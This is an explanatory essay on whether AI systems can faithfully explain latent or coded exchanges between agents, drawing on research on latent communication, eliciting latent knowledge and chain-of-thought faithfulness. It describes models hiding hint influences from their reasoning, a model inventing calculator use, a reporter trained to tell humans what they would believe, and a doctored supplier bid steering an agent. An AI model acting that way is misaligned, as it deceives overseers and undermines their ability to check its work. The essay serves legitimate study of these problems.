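# Can an AI faithfully explain an opaque exchange between AI systems after the fact?

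## What makes an exchange opaque, and what a faithful account would have to say

Many AI systems now consist of several agents. An agent is a program in which a language model reads a situation, picks an action and carries it out. Agents that share a job send one another messages. For example, a planner hands a plan to a coder, and a critic sends it back with objections. An exchange is made up of these messages and the actions that follow from them. To find out afterwards what happened, someone can read the log or ask an AI, either one of the agents that took part or an outside model. The AI's answer is an account of the exchange, and the AI is the explainer.

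When agents write in plain language, an account of their exchange is a convenience, because anyone who doubts it can read the messages. Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of newer ways for agents to communicate, that a trail of text messages also serves as an audit log. An account of an opaque exchange is harder to check, because a human cannot follow the exchange as it happens and may only ever read the account.

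Suppose a furniture maker runs two purchasing agents. Agent A reads the bids and delivery histories of three timber suppliers, Northgate, Halden and Orsa. It passes its assessment to agent B as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, with no accompanying text. Apart from this vector, agent B has seen only the prices, and it orders from Halden although Northgate was cheaper. A week later the purchasing manager asks an AI why, and it answers, "Agent A warned that Northgate delivers late, so agent B chose Halden." That would explain the order, but the manager cannot tell from reading the answer whether it is true.

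### Four sources of opacity

The simplest reason an exchange can be opaque is its volume. If a thousand agents each write one hundred-word message an hour, they produce 100,000 words an hour. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours to read one hour's messages, even if all of them were in perfect English. Investigators faced a problem of this kind after about 1,200 agents shared a message board in July 2026. The explainer then has to select and summarise, and a reader who doubts the account can still check the original passage if the account cites it.

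Agents can also abbreviate their messages until outsiders can't read them. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a medical emergency with a fictional patient. One agent saw the symptoms, the other had the table of treatments, and every character they sent used up a second. When they had 2,000 seconds, the agents kept to English. When they had 150 seconds, plus a channel where they could discuss earlier rounds without using up time, models such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 developed private codes. GPT 5.4 sent the message "@L12gA" to mean that a gentle tone should be sounded at all six faces of the patient for 12 seconds, starting from the left. A reader who knows the meaning can guess that L is left and g is gentle, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues think most people would struggle to decode the message unaided. Average perplexity,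 which measures how poorly a model of English predicts a text, rose from about 320 with 2,000 seconds and no extra channel to about 1,700 with 150 seconds and the channel. The agents were cooperating under time pressure, and nobody had rewarded them for hiding anything.

The agents agreed on their code in writing, so a later explainer can look up the symbols if it has access to the free channel. If it has only the clipped messages, it must infer the meanings from what the agents did next.

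Learned codes have no such key, because they develop during training without anyone writing down definitions. Two networks earn reward when the receiver acts correctly on the sender's signals, and over many rounds their weights settle on signals that work. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes such protocols as efficient but opaque, and says attempts to translate them into natural language are unreliable. It proposes avoiding translation by testing agents on shared events beforehand and restricting them to terms on which they agree.

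Latent messages also do without symbols. The agents send each other the numbers with which a network computes, and as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out, a third party can no longer read the exchange. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents in deployed systems still communicate only in natural-language text, so what is known about latent messages comes from research prototypes.

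### How a latent message travels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called an embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token's position, each layer outputs a hidden state, a list of often 4,096 or more numbers that reflects the token and any relevant earlier text. From the last layer's hidden state, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

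Each layer also computes two vectors for every position, a key and a value. At later positions, the layer compares the current state with the earlier keys and mixes in the values from the positions that match. This is how earlier text influences later text. The model keeps the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them, and this store is called the key-value cache, or KV cache.

When a model picks a single token, it discards most of what its hidden state could hold. Liu estimates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while one hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This gap explains why engineers would like models to exchange hidden states instead of text. But a hidden state may hold less information than its capacity allows, and experiments are needed to determine whether receivers use latent messages.

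An early method, CIPHER, stays close to text. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, let models debate a question without ever committing to a token. At each step the sender emits the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar{e} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\, e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $e_i$ is its embedding and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A model that splits its probability between "9" and "6" sends a blend of the two embeddings, where text would have forced it to pick one, perhaps the wrong one. People can still partly read the message by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. But this gives only one token per position, so it recovers roughly what ordinary text would have carried and loses the blend, which was the reason for using the method.

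Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, send hidden states instead, in a system they call Interlat. The sender composes a plan of $L$ tokens, and the system keeps the last-layer hidden state from just before each token, $h_1$ to $h_L$. The receiver's input then looks like this:

$$E = (\,t_1, \dots, t_m,\; b,\; h_1, \dots, h_L,\; c\,)$$

The entries $t_1$ to $t_m$ are the ordinary embeddings of the receiver's task, and $b$ and $c$ are the embeddings of two markers that open and close the latent message. A small trained adapter rescales the hidden states, which then go between the markers in place of the words of the plan. If agents A and B used Interlat, any warning about Northgate would have to be between those two markers.

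In this version the sender had a plan in words, and an operator who kept it has at least a rough guide to the vectors. Du and colleagues also trained a sender that shortens the message to as few as eight vectors. This sender feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input and never produces a token, so there is no text to keep.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that needs no training. Each agent reads its prompt, then feeds its own hidden states back in as input for up to 80 steps. A fixed linear map first brings these states into the range of normal embeddings. The system then copies the agent's KV cache from every layer and prepends it to the next agent's cache. Only the last agent writes text. Zou and colleagues prove that the receiver's output is the same as if it had taken in the sender's output directly.

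The cache covers the sender's entire prompt, so A sent B everything it had read plus whatever it computed from that. Zou and colleagues estimate how much text a lossless rendering would take. If models store concepts as directions in hidden-state space, the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to $d\,m/\log V$, with $m$ latent steps of $d$ numbers each. For the Qwen3-14B model, they put this at a factor of about 471 over text. A two-sentence account leaves out nearly all of that, but it could still be right about what led B to order from Halden, which is all the manager wanted to know.

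The methods so far append something to the receiver's input or cache. *Cache-to-Cache* (C2C; Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) instead alters the receiver's cache in place, and the two models may come from different families. Both models read the same input. A separately trained network, the fuser, takes both models' caches at matched layers and adds a correction to the receiver's, and a learned gate at each layer determines whether the correction is applied. In one timing test, the sender produced no tokens, compared with 80 when it had to write out an analysis, and the total time fell from 1,596 to 445 milliseconds. The correction depends on the fuser as much as on the sender, so a record of a C2C exchange is incomplete without the fuser's weights.

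### Who can explain, and from what

Agent B made the choice, but when asked about it a week later, it ordinarily has only text to work from: its instructions, the prices, the order it placed, and any reasoning it wrote down at the time. It no longer has the hidden states from when it chose, and the text doesn't include A's vector, so B can only guess about A's message, much as a stranger would. Agent A can reread the delivery histories, but it has no information about how B reacted.

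A model is somewhat better placed to explain an exchange while the original session is still open, because the KV cache still holds keys and values from earlier positions and the model draws on them as it answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect a concept that experimenters injected into their activations, even after the injection has stopped. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and to tell them apart from text they have read, with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally the best at such tasks. Detecting an injected concept is still much simpler than explaining a purchase.

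An outside model can read both agents' logs side by side, which neither participant normally does. But it can't see either agent's internals, and this seems to make its explanations less informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations of their own answers with outside models' explanations of the same answers. An observer could better predict what a model would do in a similar case from the model's own explanation, even when the outside model was stronger. The test cases were single judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, with no second agent sending messages.

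Verbalisers are models trained to describe another model's hidden states in ordinary sentences, and they can take the vector itself as input. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) mentions Activation Oracles, which answer questions about activation vectors. It also offers a deflationary reason why models explain their own internals better than those of other models. A model already computes in its own representational space, while an outsider needs extra alignment to read it. If that is right, the advantage comes from having B's network, not from having taken part in the exchange. A fresh copy of B, given the stored vectors, would be as well placed to explain them as the B that placed the order.

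All of this depends on the record, meaning whatever survives of the exchange: messages, reasoning text, logs of actions, stored vectors, and model weights. Hidden states that nobody stored can sometimes be recovered by running the same weights over the same input. In the standard kind of language model, a hidden state depends only on the input up to its own position. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and concludes that the KV cache is an exact internal state of the system.

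To recover B's states from the moment of choice, one needs the same version of B's weights, its full input, the tokens it sampled (a second draw might come out differently) and the vectors it received from A. A transcript of B's session looks complete without the vectors, but rerunning B on the transcript alone yields the states B would have had if it had received nothing from A. Someone with a complete record of A's side can regenerate the vectors by running A first. Otherwise, someone must have saved them, which takes far more storage than saving tokens. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes 16 kilobytes, while the number that identifies a token fits in three bytes.

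Even a complete record may allow only an approximate rerun. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a model's forward pass can be deterministic while a server's results still vary from the user's point of view. The main cause is that the server's load changes, and with it the number of requests the server processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025). This matters little for a text exchange, because the rerun follows the recorded tokens despite any differences in rounding. A LatentMAS agent produces no tokens between its steps, so a rerun has none to follow there, and small differences could build up over 80 steps.

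### Four claims in one sentence

"Agent A warned that Northgate delivers late, so agent B chose Halden." The manager hears one explanation, but it contains four claims.

"B ordered from Halden" is a claim about what was done. It is true if the order exists, and a person can determine that from the purchasing system's log without help from any AI.

A workable reading of the claim that the vector contained a warning about Northgate's deliveries is that A would have sent a recognisably different vector if Northgate's delivery record had been clean. Zhang and Emu (2026) use a similar test in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, where they check whether a fact about the sender, such as whether its own answer was correct, can be decoded from the message. There may also be messages that no sentence describes quite accurately. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability*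 that researchers could locate a representation, manipulate it and measure its effects without having an adequate human concept for what it represents. They acknowledge that whether trained models contain such representations is an open empirical question.

The word "so" implies that the message caused what the receiver did. Zhang and Emu insist that being able to decode a fact from a message is no evidence that the receiver used it. The causal claim is true if B would have chosen differently after receiving a different message, with B's context, weights and everything downstream held fixed. If B still orders from Halden after someone swaps in a vector without the warning, then the warning did not cause the order, however clearly the original vector contained it. Deleting the vector and seeing B choose differently would not be enough to show that the warning caused the order, because the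 presence of a message can affect a receiver whatever the message contains. Zhang and Emu therefore also substitute a message that the same sender produced for a different example. The procedure is simpler with text messages, and the GlossoGen platform already lets a researcher rewind a run, edit one message and continue from there.

Finally, "warned" suggests that A had a reason for sending the vector. A may have flagged Northgate because the delivery history showed late shipments, because A's instructions favoured Halden, or because Halden had slipped a sentence into its bid that steered A. The vector and its effect on B could be identical in all three cases, in which case studying the vector and B would not show which reason was the real one. An account of A's reason is true if the factor it names is the one whose removal would have changed what A sent, and checking that requires A's inputs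 and weights. The manager who suspects a doctored bid needs only this causal answer, so whether an AI has purposes in some richer sense can stay open here.

### Faithful and plausible

The usual terms for judging such accounts come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce the sort of thing people say when they explain a decision, but nothing in its training connects that text to the model whose decision it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and they imagine a judge who relies on one while reading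 a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

They also rule out the most obvious check, which is to ask people whether the explanation looks right. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the punctuation would make them suspicious of wrong answers, but every highlight would still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

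Mayne and colleagues think this framework leaves the practical details underspecified, and they add the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The manager could test an explanation of the timber order by using it to predict what B would do if Northgate had always delivered on time, and then running that case. The punctuation trick doesn't help here, because the observer has to predict the model's answer whether it is right or wrong. An unfaithful account can still pass this test by coincidence. If every late supplier in the company's files is also small, an account that cites lateness will predict B's orders very well even if B was reacting to size.

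Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about one model and one decision. A faithful account of an exchange has to cover at least two models and whatever passed between them, stating what the agents actually said and did and what caused it. Their advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree is even more useful here. They think nobody is likely to find a strictly faithful explanation, and would instead ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and on which inputs. The degree may also differ between claims about the timber order. The manager might have excellent grounds to believe that B ordered from Halden, moderate grounds to believe that the vector contained a warning, and no grounds for any view of why A sent it.

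## Theoretical reasons why an account can be convincing and wrong

When the manager asks agent B why it ordered from Halden, B produces its answer the way it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that such an answer isn't an explanation.

### Explaining a computation without seeing it

Sarkar argues that when someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again on a text that now includes the output and the question, and continues that text with whatever its training makes likely. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the activations, parameters or training data behind the output. If the model has no access to these while it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them. In Sarkar's view, asking for the decision and the explanation in a single prompt may change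 the decision, but it gives the model no more access to the mechanism.

Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument but states its conditional premise as fact, that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. A model also names the capital of France correctly by predicting tokens, so the fact that an account was produced this way tells us little about whether it is accurate. That depends on the information that goes into the prediction. The premise is at least partly false while B's session is still open, because B can draw on its cache, but it is true a week later,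 when B has only a transcript.

B's answer could still be correct. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, explain how this happens with people. In one study, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

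In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name the first detergent that came to mind. Word pairs like this raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide." These students were in roughly B's position, because something they had taken in earlier affected their choice and they gave a different reason for it.

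Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. They support this with an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a job applicant's file and made four judgements about her. The experimenters varied five details, including her grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgements. The correlations between these guesses and the women's reports ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

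When the women judged the applicant's intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the women's reports had correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. Most people have a fair idea of what makes an applicant look intelligent, so a report based on that idea is accurate without introspection. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

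*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively. It also objects that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted, and that the comparison with outsiders is confounded. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies don't show people could never report such influences accurately.

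Even so, the comparison with an outsider is useful to the manager. She could show a colleague only the prices and the order, and ask why a purchasing agent would pass over the cheapest supplier. One of the colleague's first guesses would probably be that the supplier delivers late. B's answer is therefore weak evidence that B knows anything about A's message, even if the answer is true. Nisbett and Wilson also expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what influenced them and fill the gap with a theory. An agent that loses its hidden states when the session closes is in that position immediately.

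The best reply to the access argument is that a model may have learned true regularities about itself. If training has taught B that it tends to favour the supplier listed first, B can report this without observing any particular computation, just as a shopper who has read about the stockings could say, "I probably picked it because it was on the right." Experiments on self-explanation can test how well models do this. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that when small models stated what change to the input would have changed their answer, the statement could be faithful, and researchers could check it by making the change. Herrewijnen and colleagues caution that removing a comma can change a model's output, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

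An account can also be right about how B usually behaves but wrong about what happened on this occasion. Nisbett and Wilson make the same point about people, whose theories about themselves are often correct in general but wrong in a particular case. B may usually avoid late suppliers, but it may have ordered from Halden this time because of something else in the vector.

### Training that rewards what a human would believe

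The company could train a separate explainer and give it access to the vectors. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows why the training might produce convincing answers instead of true ones.

Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery and chooses its actions by predicting what the security camera will show. Some sequences of actions end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera, and the footage still looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the model has to take the tampering into account, so its internal computation contains information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues then add a reporter, an extra output that uses this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

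The reporter could work in two ways. A direct translator puts what the model has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted footage and gives that as the answer. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a good fake, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is still there.

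People can only train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer. Call this set of cases $D$. For a case $x$, let $y(x)$ be the human's label, $t(x)$ the direct translator's answer and $s(x)$ the human simulator's answer. In these cases, what the human believes is also what happened, so as long as the model has understood the case too,

$$t(x) = s(x) = y(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

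Any score that compares answers with labels is then the same for both reporters, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. They differ only when a human would be fooled, and the trainers had to leave those cases out because they couldn't label them. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If the labellers get 2 cases in 100 wrong, a perfect direct translator scores 98, while a human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100.

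In the timber company, a human simulator would ignore most of A's vector. It would look at the prices and the order and tell the manager what she would have concluded herself, probably that Northgate delivers late. She would find this convincing because it is her own best guess, so asking her to rate the answer would not expose the problem.

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of remedies and try to break each one. One is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the case truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a human could find, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees no tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. But a reporter that imitates a human who checks all hundred flaws gets every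 such case right, though it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

AI assistants could help labellers learn more about the world, which would narrow the gap between what the labellers know and the information a model has learned. But ordinary training may acquire some of that information with far less compute than any process that ends with a human understanding it. In that case, given the same computing budget, the model would still contain information that its labellers lack.

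Other remedies leave the data unchanged and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have. One could penalise complexity, because a simulator seems to need a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. This fails if the AI's picture of the world is so large and strange that the dictionary becomes longer than the model of the human. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising computing time more promising, because a direct translator can reuse work the AI has already done. That penalty fails if human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation to imitate, though they could not rule out that a clever choice of cases would prevent this failure.

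One could also penalise a reporter for waiting until the AI has computed the final footage, since an honest reporter needs only the earlier steps that concern the diamond. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, then steals it only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, what the human will believe is settled but the theft is still uncertain, so a dishonest reporter can answer earlier than an honest one. Checking that answers are consistent across similar cases could also fail, because training could produce a reporter that gives whatever answers pass the checks.

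The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. A proposal won a prize if it overcame the counterexamples listed so far, and the organisation responded to the main families of winning proposals with new counterexamples. The manager might easily try two of the other suggestions. She could ask several explainers and trust them if they agree, but human simulators would also agree with one another. Or she could prefer the explainer whose answers best help her predict what happens next. In the vault, a human simulator does well on that test because it has the predicted footage and answers like a person who has already seen it.

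These worst-case arguments provide little evidence about how often training would go wrong. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe any possible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They find it plausible that even the simplest training would generalise honestly, and they end their report unsure whether there is any fundamental difficulty. Christiano gives perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

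*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, usually recovered the right answer whatever the model wrote, especially from the middle layers. This is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that a model's hidden states can contain the truth in a readable form while its output is wrong. However, the researchers knew the right answers, and the vault problem is hardest when nobody knows them.

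All of this assumes that the explainer received A's vector. If it didn't, it can't be a direct translator of that vector, however honest its training has made it.

### What fits into a hundred words

An explainer with full access to the vector still has to write something short enough to read. A token chosen from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens conveys at most $\log_2 V$ bits. That limit is 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and 17 bits for one of 131,072, the range Liu reports. Liu's figure of 40,000 bits for a hidden state is conservative, since 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each come to 131,072 bits.

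A hundred English words are about 130 tokens. At 15 bits per token, they hold at most 1,950 bits, and as a share of one hidden state this is

$$\frac{130 \times 15}{40{,}000} \approx 0.05.$$

A hundred-word account therefore has room for about 5% of the raw capacity of a single hidden state, or 1.5% using the larger figure. Even the shortened messages in Interlat contained eight vectors, which lowers the share to 0.6%. Writing out one hidden state in full at this rate would take about 2,700 tokens, or some 2,000 words. The real shares must be smaller and the real length greater, because the figure of 15 bits per token is correct only if every token is equally likely at every point, and in readable English most tokens are not.

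Many different hidden-state vectors must therefore share the same account. There are at most $2^{1950}$ accounts of this length and about $2^{40{,}000}$ possible vectors, so each account must cover, on average, at least about $2^{38{,}050}$ vectors. "A warned that Northgate delivers late" might be true of a huge number of vectors, including some that also contained a recommendation of Halden.

But capacity is a poor measure of what a message contains. The 40,000 bits count every possible setting of the numbers, including settings that differ too little to affect what B does. A form with a thousand boxes has plenty of capacity even if everyone fills in only their name. Answering the manager's question also takes far fewer bits. B had three suppliers to choose from, so saying which one it chose takes only $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. Whether B would have chosen Northgate without the warning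 is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes one bit, and a hundred words can easily hold both answers.

The arithmetic therefore rules out a complete account but does not affect whether a particular statement is true. The explainer has to choose what to mention. Suppose A's vector contained both a warning about Northgate and a preference for Halden that A had picked up from a doctored bid. If the manager asks whether A warned about late deliveries, the correct answer is yes, but she learns nothing about the bid unless she thinks to ask. Making the agents write to each other in English would help her, but even readable text can carry content that its reader does not see.

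### Distinctions for which people have no word

The warning about Northgate might not be something English can express, though we have assumed so far that it is. Training rewards agents for making any distinction that helps them do their job, whether or not people have a name for it. A's vector might track some combination of season, route, order size and bid wording that tends to precede trouble with a supplier. An explainer that has to answer in ordinary words will use the nearest phrase, perhaps "delivers late".

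Suppose that phrase fits A's distinction for 92 of the company's 100 suppliers. The account would pass most checks and help the manager predict many of B's orders, but it would be false for the other eight suppliers. If Northgate were one of them, the manager could end up complaining to it about delays that never happened.

Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI and the human divide up the world differently. Some mismatches are harmless. If an AI records what is at every point in space, you can tell whether the diamond is in the vault by checking the points inside it. Answering such questions is harder when the AI uses broader concepts than people do, such as when it predicts social trends without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases, where the AI's internal quantities don't look like concepts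 at all.

The mismatch also defeats one of the more ambitious remedies for the vault. The idea was to find the change in people's picture of the world that would let them predict the footage best, then have them label cases using the improved picture. The best picture might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not be able to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

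A missing word may be only a temporary obstacle, since people can coin a new one. An explainer could also describe A's distinction at length, or list suppliers on either side of it. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the computer code that runs our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the code, but far less time to work out which parts of it correspond to familiar objects. Many questions can also be answered without the AI's concepts. For example, the manager can learn whether B would have ordered from Northgate if A had sent a different vector, even if the manager has no name for what A's vector tracked.

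No one knows how often any of this happens, and Christiano and colleagues allow that language models may mostly use the same concepts as people. Humans have a milder form of the problem. Nisbett and Wilson cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which refers to skills and fine distinctions that people have mastered but can't put into words. With an AI, researchers may at least be able to locate the relevant hidden state, although describing it is a separate task.

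Even if "delivers late" is exactly what A's vector expressed, the manager has so far learned only about A, not about Northgate. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) discusses the same gap in science, where researchers explain a model to learn about what it predicts. They can check that the model's predictions come true and that the explanation fits the model, but neither check establishes that the world works the way the model does. A could be very good at spotting troublesome suppliers by features that have nothing to do with why they cause trouble. The manager still has to look at Northgate's delivery records before she drops it.

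## Experiments on models explaining their own past answers

Explanations are easiest to test when a single model explains one of its own answers. No other agent or vector is involved, and a researcher can plant a known influence in the question and check whether the model mentions it. If models do badly on this test, nobody should expect agent B to explain the timber order well.

### Hints that go unmentioned

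Turpin and colleagues planted influences of this kind in 2023, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the sample questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted with these biases, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, takes this as evidence of a structural gap between the reasoning a model reports and the factors that drive its answers.

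Later work studied reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before they answer. This training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Young cites a comparison by Feng and colleagues in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it covered only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. They counted how often a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, using only questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. Young reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still omit what changed the answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning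 to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, and the hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

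These rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so it would be a mistake to treat any single figure as a model's true rate.

In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. They may also omit it for brevity, since a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it. In both cases, a company that keeps its agents' answers but deletes their reasoning loses most of the acknowledgements.

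Models may also omit some kinds of influence more often than others. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents treat messages from other agents the same way, their accounts would mainly omit good advice, making it hard to tell which agent contributed what, even without deliberate concealment.

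### A wrong account of a correct sum

In hint studies, researchers infer an influence from a changed answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers instead traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the result as near 92, while the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the result ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

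The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, so most people would find the explanation convincing. But the traced computation used a different method, and asking about it afterwards did not change the computation.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while separately developing the circuits that do the sums. Nisbett and Wilson's participants similarly explained their choices with a commonly held theory of why people choose things.

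Another example is closer to the hint studies. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model can't compute that cosine directly, so it worked backwards from the user's answer to get a cosine of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as a step on the way to 4. Suppressing the internal features for "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, which supports this interpretation. When the user didn't suggest an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

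The researchers caution that their tracing method is incomplete and that these are single cases. Someone who believed the model's mistaken account of its addition, that it carries the 1, would still correctly predict its answer to 36 + 59 and to most other easy sums. The manager might not mind such an error if she only wants to know what B will order next time.

### Explanations that help people predict

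Mayne and colleagues measure this kind of usefulness with a predictive test. A model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Another language model, the predictor, receives the first case and the answer. It guesses how the original model will judge the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then check both guesses against the original model's judgment of the second patient.

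If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, its errors fall from 30 in 100 cases to 20. The gain is $0.10/0.30$, or about 33%, which is the net share of errors removed. The explanations might, for example, have corrected 15 wrong guesses and made 5 correct ones wrong. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations caused more errors than they corrected.

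Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5% and increases in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. No explanation could prevent some of the remaining errors, because models can answer the same question differently on different tries. Qwen3-32B's explanations gave a gain of 35.6%, while knowing its most likely answer to every question would have given 77.8%.

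Explanations could also help because the predictor can learn what to look for from any sensible remark about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, but the differences were small. The gain for the Claude 4.5 models was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with explanations from other families. The GPT-5 models had the largest difference, 35.9% against 31.7%.

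So outsiders achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain. Models pass the test Nisbett and Wilson proposed, in which a report has to beat an outsider's guess, but their explanations are useful mostly because of general knowledge about how such decisions are usually made. The remaining advantage doesn't come only from rereading their own reasoning, because the Gemma 3 models write no separate reasoning and still did slightly better with their own explanations than with outsiders'.

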